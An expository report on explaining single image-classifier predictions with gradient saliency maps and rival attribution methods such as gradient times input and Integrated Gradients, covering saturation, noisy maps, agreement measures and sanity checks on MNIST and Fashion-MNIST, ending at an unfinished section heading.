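# Attributing a single neural-network prediction to input features: gradient saliency, its rivals and the tests of both

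## What it means to attribute one prediction to pixels

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels. The list of scores is an *attribution*, and the same scores drawn as an image, one value per pixel, make a *saliency map*. The simplest method scores each pixel by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that pixel, called the *plain gradient*. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other methods, most of them meant to improve on it. Two methods applied to the same prediction often rank the pixels quite differently, and researchers have not agreed on how to tell which one is right.

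### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function from input features to *class scores*, which many papers call logits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and a classifier with ten classes turns that list into ten scores, one per class. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this function as $S: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$, with $d$ input features and $C$ classes. Each score can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

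A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The softmax turns scores of 5, 2 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 95%, 5% and just under 1%. Every probability depends on every score, so the probability of "3" can rise only because the score for "8" has fallen. That is a good reason to explain the class score instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines the quantity to be explained as the score before the softmax, but *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), allows either the score or the probability.

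Inside the function sits a stack of layers. Wang and colleagues write a network with $m$ layers as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ is a list of constants (the biases), and $\phi$ is a non-linear function that acts on one number at a time. Without $\phi$, the network would be a single linear function. The usual $\phi$ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$.

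Backpropagation computes the derivatives of such a stack by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. At a weight it multiplies by the weight; at a ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit's input was positive and by 0 if it was negative. A toy network with two pixels and one hidden unit might compute the score $S = 3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$ the unit is on, the score is 4.5, and the derivatives are 6 for the first pixel and −3 for the second. At $x_1 = 0.2$, $x_2 = 0.9$ the unit is off and both derivatives are zero. In a real network, one backward pass computes the derivatives of a class score for all the pixels in the same way. Training uses backpropagation to get derivatives with respect to the weights, while gradient-based attribution holds the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

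Derivatives with respect to pixels have a hostile use as well. Someone who knows how the score reacts to each pixel can nudge all of them slightly in the directions that hurt the correct class most, and the network will often change its answer although a person sees the same picture. *Adversarial training* is a defence against this. At each training step the developer looks for the worst small change $\delta$ to each image and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly:

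$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(S_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the training loss, $y$ for the correct label and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed. The procedure affects saliency maps because it alters how the score responds to small changes in pixels, which is what the plain gradient measures.

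### One prediction, after training

Attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction for one image. A pixel that scores high in one handwritten 7 need not score high in another. Attribution is also post hoc, meaning that it is applied to a model that is already trained and does not change it. Wang and colleagues contrast post hoc explanation with models that a person can follow directly, such as a small decision tree, which need no separate explanation.

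An attribution is a statement about the model. Wang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Ribeiro and colleagues observed a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map with high scores on the snow would be correct about that classifier, but it would not be evidence that snow has anything to do with being a wolf.

Sarpong and Commey give another reason to separate attribution from causal analysis. A causal effect is what happens to the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside, and in the world features rarely change alone. Most attribution methods, including all those built on gradients, compute something weaker, an association relative to a chosen point of comparison. This association is causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which papers seldom state. Anyone can change a pixel and run the network again, but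 the result only shows how the function behaves at that input, which may look unlike any image a camera would produce.

### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Much of the experimental work uses two small image collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST contains handwritten digits, compiled in the 1990s from the handwriting of US census staff and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, with light strokes on black. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing instead of digits. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built it from product photographs of the online retailer Zalando. They trimmed each thumbnail, shrank its longer edge to 28 pixels, sharpened it, centred it and inverted the brightness to make the pale background dark. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the original background. The ten classes,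 with 7,000 images each, are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot.

Images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) are harder to classify than images of handwritten digits (MNIST). In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings. Neural networks had by then passed 99.7% on MNIST.

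The more important difference for attribution is the amount of black. Graham (2013) counted an average of 150 non-zero pixels in an MNIST digit, or 19% of 784, in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) likewise put the black share at nearly 80% in *A Note about*. Many of these pixels are black in every image because the makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and left a margin around it. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) notes that MNIST has significantly more pixels that never or hardly ever change than Fashion-MNIST. Any method that multiplies a derivative by the pixel's own value gives each black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network has learned, so the remaining scores trace the digit.

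Xiao and colleagues say MNIST is popular because it is small enough for researchers to check an idea quickly and every machine-learning library supports it. It also suits explanation research because any reader knows what a 3 looks like, and because some tests of attributions require training a new network for each setting. Sarpong and Commey say this retraining takes so much computation that researchers have applied it only at small scale. Researchers still use MNIST. *SSplain* (2025) presents a method for explaining diagnoses of an eye disease in premature babies, and also tests it on 500 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with networks that are 98.53% accurate on the first and 88.67% on the second. Findings on such images may not hold for photographs, where black is just another colour.

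### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. In most of machine learning, it is a simple method that a new one must beat. In work on attribution, it is often an input that represents "nothing there", and a method measures each pixel's contribution relative to it. Sarpong and Commey use both meanings. They describe one explanation method as a widely used baseline against attribution methods, and elsewhere list the possible baselines as an all-zero input, the average of the data, a sample from the training set or a blurred copy of the image.

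To avoid confusion, this report calls a method that others are meant to outperform a *comparison method*, and an input that represents the absence of content a *reference input*. The plain gradient is the usual comparison method. A black image is the usual reference input for MNIST, because an MNIST image with nothing written on it would be black.

A *signed* map distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it, while an *absolute* map shows only the size of each score. In the toy network above, the signed scores 6 and −3 become 6 and 3 in an absolute map, which no longer shows that the second pixel counted against the class.

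### Why there is usually no correct map

For almost any real network, there is no correct saliency map to test others against. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that there is one prediction but $d$ unknown scores, so even requiring the scores to add up to the prediction leaves infinitely many solutions. The second is that "importance" has no rigorous definition.

A single ReLU unit shows why attribution is difficult. Let $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and set both pixels to 1, so that the score is 1. Changing either pixel to 0 lowers the score to 0. By that measure, each pixel is responsible for the whole score, and the two contributions add up to 2. If they must add up to 1, giving each pixel half seems fair, but fairness is a criterion added by the person doing the attribution. The network's formula, though completely known, does not determine how to divide the score.

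People cannot determine the correct attribution by looking, either. Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece on language processing, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draws a distinction that also applies to images. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Human judgement measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. They object to human-made answer keys on similar grounds, since an answer key records what the model should have used, while an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

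Suppose the network calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, but the saliency map outlines the dog. The map is plausible but unfaithful, because it hides the network's reliance on the snow. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case in high-stakes settings, such as when a judge relies on an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending.

Showing that explanations help users does not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

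Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, of roughly six kinds:

- Theorems establish what a method guarantees for every network, for instance *completeness*, which means that the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the reference input.
- In a randomisation test the experimenter replaces the network's weights, or the labels it was trained on, with random ones and checks whether the map changes.
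- A removal test measures how much the prediction, or a retrained model, suffers when highly ranked pixels are deleted.
- For a planted-feature test someone builds the data so as to know in advance which features decide the label.
- Stability tests check whether the map stays much the same when the image changes very slightly.
- Studies with people measure whether the maps help anyone do a task.

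Each kind of evidence rests on assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the simplest removal tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. They decline to endorse this assumption, and the two-pixel unit above violates it. Stability tests rest on the assumption that a model which gives similar outputs for similar inputs reached them by similar reasoning. Because no method will satisfy such assumptions everywhere, Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. The problem is still open six years later. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the same reliance on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and conclusions about faithfulness that can vary with the task and the model.

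### Measuring whether two maps agree

Several of these tests end with two maps side by side and the question of how alike they are. The commonest measure is *Spearman rank correlation*. Sort the pixels of each map from lowest score to highest, replace each score by its place in the order, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists of places. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) gives the formula for maps $A$ and $B$ with ranks $R(A)$ and $R(B)$:

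$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is the covariance of two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which uses the measure to compare activity inside networks, explains that 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no more overlap than chance would give. The measure ignores the sizes of the scores. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) defends this by arguing that a local explanation is mainly useful for how it ranks the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

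Taking the absolute values of the scores can drastically change the correlation between two maps. If the sign of every score in a map is reversed, the new map's correlation with the original is −1 with signed scores and 1 with absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions, partly because some maps keep their outline while their signs scramble.

The other detail is that shared zeros raise the correlation. All the zeros in an absolute map tie for last place, so when two maps have zeros at the same pixels, the measure counts that as agreement. Sundararajan and Taly took random positive vectors of length 784, the size of an MNIST image, and found a correlation above 0.8 once half the positions were zero in both. With four fifths of the positions at zero, the share of black pixels in MNIST, the expected correlation between two otherwise unrelated maps is about 0.98.

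*Structural similarity*, or SSIM, comes from research on image and video quality and is meant to reflect more closely what a viewer would notice. It slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark at each position, then averages the results over the whole image. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Two maps with the same outlines can therefore get a high SSIM even when their most important pixels differ. Adebayo and colleagues use it alongside Spearman correlation for maps of photographs, but caution that how to quantify human visual perception is still being researched.

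## The plain gradient as a saliency map

The idea of explaining one prediction by its derivative is older than the deep networks on which researchers now use it. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, complained that most methods ranked features for a whole data set, and that only decision trees gave reasons for a single case. Their remedy was an *explanation vector*, the gradient of the class probability at the input in question. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the positive class, the explanation at $x_0$ is

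$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry means that slightly increasing that feature would raise the probability, and the entry's size gives the strength of the effect.

Baehrens and colleagues tried this on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a support vector machine to separate 2s from 8s. Support vector machines don't output probabilities, so they built a smooth approximation of the classifier and differentiated that. For some of the 2s, the explanation vector marked blank areas where an 8 would have ink. Adding ink there changed the predicted label to 8.

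Their larger test used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract the harm had negative ones. In steroids, however, the gradient for one harmful substructure, the epoxide, was close to zero, an exception that no ranking for the whole data set could have shown. Chemists had established that steroids are immune to the epoxide.

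*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to deep image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The map they computed from it is what most researchers now mean by "vanilla gradient" or simply "saliency".

### Computing the map

The procedure of Simonyan and colleagues has four steps:

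1. Run the image through the trained network and choose one class score, usually the highest.
2. Run one backward pass from that score to the pixels. A colour photograph gets three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three values.

The map is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $w_{ijk}$ is the derivative at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $k$. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets 0.5, and the map doesn't show that this value came from green. Greyscale images such as MNIST digits have only one channel, so they don't need the maximum. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged each map over ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph, so their published maps are probably somewhat smoother than maps from a single backward pass.

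They then used the maps to locate objects, although they had trained the network only on labels for whole images. They took the top 5% of pixels in a map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program, GraphCut, used these colours to separate object from background, and they took the largest connected piece of object as the answer. They needed the colour step because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, the method had an error of 46.4% when allowed five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The researchers' own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had done worse than the saliency method, at 50.0%. The gradient therefore carries information about where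 objects are, but it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the gradient and how much from the colour segmentation.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by starting from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of a weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

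$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_0}$$

In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until a change in the image switches some hidden unit on or off. After that, the weights $w_i$ may be quite different.

The expansion predicts how the score changes when the pixels change a little, which is different from dividing the present score among them. The difference appears even in a linear model. Let $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, with the first pixel white ($x_1 = 1$) and the second black ($x_2 = 0$). The score is 2, and all of it comes from the first pixel. But the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 5 for the second, so the saliency map is brightest on the pixel that contributed nothing. The missing strokes that Baehrens and colleagues found in their 2s are the same effect, which is useful to someone who wants to know what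 would change the answer.

Simonyan and colleagues offered a second interpretation, in which large derivatives mark the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. This follows from calculus. They also expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is an assumption about what networks learn, and the contest result only partly supports it.

### Saturation

The gap between sensitivity and contribution becomes total in a network with two pixels and one hidden unit:

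$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this network to show that gradients can miss a pixel's contribution to the score. For the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, the hidden unit receives $1 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and is off, so the score is 1. For a black input, $(0, 0)$, the unit receives 1 and the score is 0. The two pixels have therefore raised the score from 0 to 1. But the derivative for each pixel is 1 only while $x_1 + x_2 < 1$. Above that sum the function is flat, so at $(1, 0.5)$ both gradients are 0 and the saliency map is blank.

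This is *saturation*, where the class score no longer changes with a pixel, so the gradient is zero although the pixel mattered. The gradient is correct, since small changes to either pixel don't affect the score. Deleting pixels one at a time does not reliably solve the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that at $(1, 1)$, blackening either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, and only blackening both lowers it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a rival method called Integrated Gradients, gives a simpler example with one pixel, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose score rises from 0 to 1 and goes flat at $x = 1$.

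Baehrens and colleagues had already described this problem. The class probability can peak in the middle of a cluster of similar examples, and the gradient is zero at a peak. They suggested using second derivatives, which show which feature lowers the probability when it changes, but not in which direction the feature should move. They conceded that this fails wherever the function is flat. It fails for the two-pixel network because all the second derivatives at $(1, 0.5)$ are also zero.

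Saturation also occurs with activation functions smoother than the ReLU. According to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), these functions make the gradients tiny instead of exactly zero. A large network seldom produces a blank map, since some of its many units are always on. More likely, the map omits the saturated evidence and highlights weaker evidence, and the viewer cannot tell this from the map alone.

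### Why the maps look noisy

Saturation can explain why an important pixel is dark, but not why bright specks are scattered over the background. These specks are the first thing most people notice in a gradient map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) tries to reduce them by averaging the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

One possible cause is the ReLU, whose derivative jumps. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Its gradient is 0 just below $x = 10$ and 1 just above, although the output barely changes. A deep network contains many such jumps, and an imperceptible change to an image can cross several of them.

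In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out how jumps in the gradient add up with depth. They built networks with random weights, one input and one output, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each value to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring values were almost unrelated.

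They also proved a result about the rate. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every unit along it is on. Suppose that a typical input turns on half the units in each layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Then, at each layer, only half of the active paths of one input stay active for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

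$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which for ten layers is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay greatly. Combined with a standard rescaling of each layer's activity, they bring it down to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$.

This is the best mathematical account of erratic gradients, but it covers less than people sometimes assume. The theorem holds for random weights, whereas saliency maps come from trained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. The theorem also compares the gradients of two different inputs, so it does not cover speckle, which is a lack of resemblance between neighbouring pixels within one gradient.

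The alternative is that the network does respond to the scattered pixels that appear as specks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) set out to refute this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the label, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as before. Its gradient maps were still non-zero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be misleading.

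That conclusion does not follow. The patch was irrelevant to the *label*, but a non-zero derivative means that the trained network's score does change, at least slightly, when the patch changes. The map was correct about the network, which had not learned to ignore the corner completely. Kim and colleagues go on to propose that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs layer after layer and leave a trace in the gradient. That explanation fits this reading better than their own. In 100 images, blanking out the network's internal activity on the object hurt its prediction of the correct class much more than blanking out activity on the background, although, judged by eye, the network kept both kinds of activity about equally often. They also point to earlier reports that adversarially trained networks have much cleaner maps. If a change in training removes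 the specks while the method of drawing the map stays the same, at least some of the noise comes from the network.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise in gradient maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. The question is still unsettled, and it matters for every technique that cleans up these maps, because removing specks that the network does respond to makes a map look cleaner but represent the network less faithfully.

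### Class score, probability or loss

The first step of the procedure, choosing what to differentiate, also changes the map. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability, while Simonyan and colleagues used the class score. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derived how the two gradients are related. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

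$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

The gradient of the chosen class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score gradient and each other class's, with the most probable of the other classes weighted most. If the network classifies an image as a 3 and the only other likely class is 8, the probability map shows the pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

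In the earlier example, three classes had scores of 5, 2 and 0 and probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1%. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises all three scores at a rate of 4, while brightening pixel B raises the first at a rate of 1, lowers the second at a rate of 3 and leaves the third unchanged. In the map of the first class's score, A gets 4 and B gets 1. The order reverses in the map of that class's probability, where A gets 0 and B gets about 0.18.

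For the correct class, the usual training loss is $-\log p_c$. Its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by $-p_c$, which is the same for every pixel. Maps of the absolute gradient of the probability, its logarithm and the loss therefore differ only in brightness. The only choice that affects the pattern is whether to use one of these or the map of the class score.

Researchers still disagree about whether to take the gradient of the class score or of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because these depend on every class's score, but they were considering a different task, generating an image that a network assigns strongly to a class. When they tried probabilities for that task, the resulting images were not visually prominent. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, since training acts only on the probabilities. They also note that adding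 a quantity equally to all the class scores alters the class-score map without altering any prediction, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network modified in this way. But they accept that the probability's gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident, and that methods prone to this problem may do better with class scores.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same weighted-difference formula for Grad-CAM, a coarser relative of the gradient map, and presents the subtraction as an advantage because it removes regions that belong to other classes. But in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods located the deciding pixels better with class scores, although their results varied a good deal between the two. The papers disagree partly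 because "Why is this a 3?" and "Why is this a 3 and not an 8?" are different questions that need different maps.

### A gradient that is not the derivative

All of this assumes that the software returns the derivative of the function the network computes. It may not, because programmers can make the backward pass treat a quantity that depends on the image as a constant, and the result still looks like a gradient map.

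Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, found such a case in their own work and measured its effect. They add a fixed rule, modelled on the Game of Life, to ordinary networks. The rule strengthens or weakens each unit according to its neighbourhood in the layer's input. In their small convolutional network, the first application of the rule averages the brightness around each position, subtracts the median of these averages and divides by the largest deviation from that median. The backward pass treated the median and the largest deviation as constants, so their saliency maps showed a surrogate for the derivative.

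As a control, they also computed the exact derivative for five networks and 1,000 test images on each data set. They scored how well each map singled out the object by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of saliency per pixel on the object to saliency per pixel off it.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two maps (median) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Size of the difference, relative to the surrogate map (median) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
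| Object score, surrogate | +1.13 | +0.64 |
| Object score, exact | +0.95 | +0.59 |
| Images that favour the object, surrogate | 100% | 83% |
| Images that favour the object, exact | 100% | 91% |

The maps rank the pixels almost identically, but the difference between them is about three quarters as large as the maps themselves. This is probably because the layer's median and maximum each pass their gradient back to a single position, so in a greyscale image the terms missing from the surrogate affect only a few pixels around two positions. A large error on a dozen pixels barely changes the ranking of all 784, so rank correlation is a poor test of whether a gradient is correct.

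A better check is finite differences, which means changing the image slightly in some direction, running the network again and comparing the change in score with the change the gradient predicts. When Cohen and Gilmore changed the contrast of the image, the exact derivative agreed with the measured change to about one part in ten million, while the surrogate was off by more than six times the true value on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a random direction, even the exact derivative was off by 36% on MNIST and 17% on Fashion-MNIST. Many positions in an image share the same background value (70% of them on MNIST), so the median falls on a tie, where the function has a kink and no true derivative.

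Because of these doubts, Cohen and Gilmore relied mainly on a test that did not use gradients. On MNIST, they replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise. Noise on the digit cut their convolutional network's accuracy from 98.8% to 60.5%, while noise on the background cut it only to 96.3%. This is consistent with saliency maps that concentrate on the digit.

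The ordinary network they used for comparison is more informative about the plain gradient because it has no surrogate. Its saliency per pixel was about three times higher on the digit than off it, yet its accuracy was 67.0% with noise on the background and 74.4% with noise on the digit. Both results can be true because the gradient only predicts the effect of tiny changes, and turning a black pixel grey or white is a large one. But anyone who had read the map as showing what the network depends on would have expected noise on the digit to reduce accuracy more.

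### Why new methods are compared with it

The plain gradient has many known weaknesses, but Kim and colleagues call it the most basic technique for interpreting deep networks and the usual point of comparison for advanced methods. One reason is that the map takes only a single backward pass. Averaging over noisy copies, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does with about 50 of them, takes about 50 times as much computation.

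The plain gradient also has almost nothing to tune. The averaging methods need a noise level and a number of copies, and methods that measure contributions need a reference input. Kim and colleagues' method blocks signals below a threshold on the way back through the network, and raising the threshold changes its maps from incomprehensible to sparse. A researcher can adjust such settings until the maps look right, which is much harder to do with the plain gradient.

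Many of the rival methods are modified gradients. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, some average it over noisy copies of the input or add it up along a path from a reference input, and some change the rule for passing backward through a ReLU. Wang and colleagues organize their survey by what each family of methods does to the gradient. Comparing such a method with the plain gradient isolates the effect of the added step. If the two do equally well in a test, the added step didn't improve the result on that test.

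The term "vanilla gradient" covers several maps, so a comparison with it is fair only if everyone uses the same one. The gradient may be of the class score or the probability, and its values may be signed or absolute. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark*, gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values, while some rival methods did not. A new method can therefore beat the signed gradient in a test where the absolute gradient would have been competitive.

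## Methods that divide the class score among pixels

The plain gradient shows how the class score would react to a small change in a pixel. Many rival methods are designed to show how much of the present score is due to that pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the difference with a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, whereas the user usually wants to know what makes it a car. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of answer local attribution and the second global attribution, although both concern a single prediction.

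### Completeness

If each pixel gets a share of the score, the shares should add up to the whole. This is *completeness*:

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Here $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the reference input, which represents the absence of content. This property is called conservation, summation-to-delta, efficiency or local accuracy, depending on the method.

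Completeness makes it possible to add up attributions over a region and read the total as a share of the prediction, which plain gradients do not allow. Montavon and colleagues mention a study that compared the total inside an object's bounding box with the total outside it to measure how much a classifier relied on the surroundings. In a chemistry example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the score for one molecule, and all other pairs for −3%.

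But completeness fixes only the total, and methods differ in how they divide it among the pixels. This makes it easy to satisfy, as Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show with a linear classifier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Suppose one pixel adds 4 to the score and another subtracts 1, so that the score is 3. A method could divide the 3 in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, and give the pixels 2.4 and 0.6. These add up to 3, but the second pixel now seems to support the class even though it lowered the score.

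### Gradient times input

The simplest way to turn sensitivity into contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input takes one backward pass and one multiplication per pixel, and keeps the signs. In the earlier linear model $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, with the first pixel white and the second black, it gives 2 and 0, which are exactly the pixels' contributions to the score. For a deep network, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input were set to zero.

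In a ReLU network without bias terms, the products add up to the score exactly. Montavon and colleagues explain why. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the input to every hidden unit, so no unit switches on or off and the score doubles too. In general $S_c(tx) = t\,S_c(x)$ for any positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = S_c(x)$$

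Most networks have biases, so the sum of the attributions can be far from the class score. Shrikumar and colleagues again use the unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ as an example. Just above $x = 10$, its output is barely more than zero, but gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to $x$. The difference comes from the bias of −10, which the map leaves out.

Gradient times input also fails under saturation. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, both derivatives are zero at $(1, 0.5)$, so the method assigns zero to both pixels even though the score is 1.

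The maps look sharper than plain gradients, but multiplying any map by a sharp image makes it sharper. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's answer to saturation, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is to take the gradient at many points instead of one. Integrated Gradients starts at the reference input and moves in a straight line to the image, brightening all the pixels at the same relative pace. It averages the gradient over the whole line, then multiplies by how far each pixel has moved:

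$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the network receives the reference input, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the image. Completeness holds because the gradient at each point gives the rate at which the score is changing, and adding up the small changes gives the total change. Economists had already used the same formula, under the name Aumann-Shapley, to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

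In the two-pixel network with a black reference, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$. The hidden unit is on while the pixel sum, $1.5\alpha$, is less than 1, so it turns off at $\alpha = 2/3$. Both derivatives are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages $2/3$. Multiplying by the pixel values 1 and 0.5 gives $(0.667, 0.333)$, which sums to 1.

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps:

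$$R_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

With ten steps in the two-pixel network, the derivatives are 1 at the first six points and 0 at the last four. The result is $(0.6, 0.3)$, which sums to 0.9 instead of 1. A hundred steps give $(0.66, 0.33)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with the difference in scores and adding steps if the two don't match.

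### Layer-wise relevance propagation

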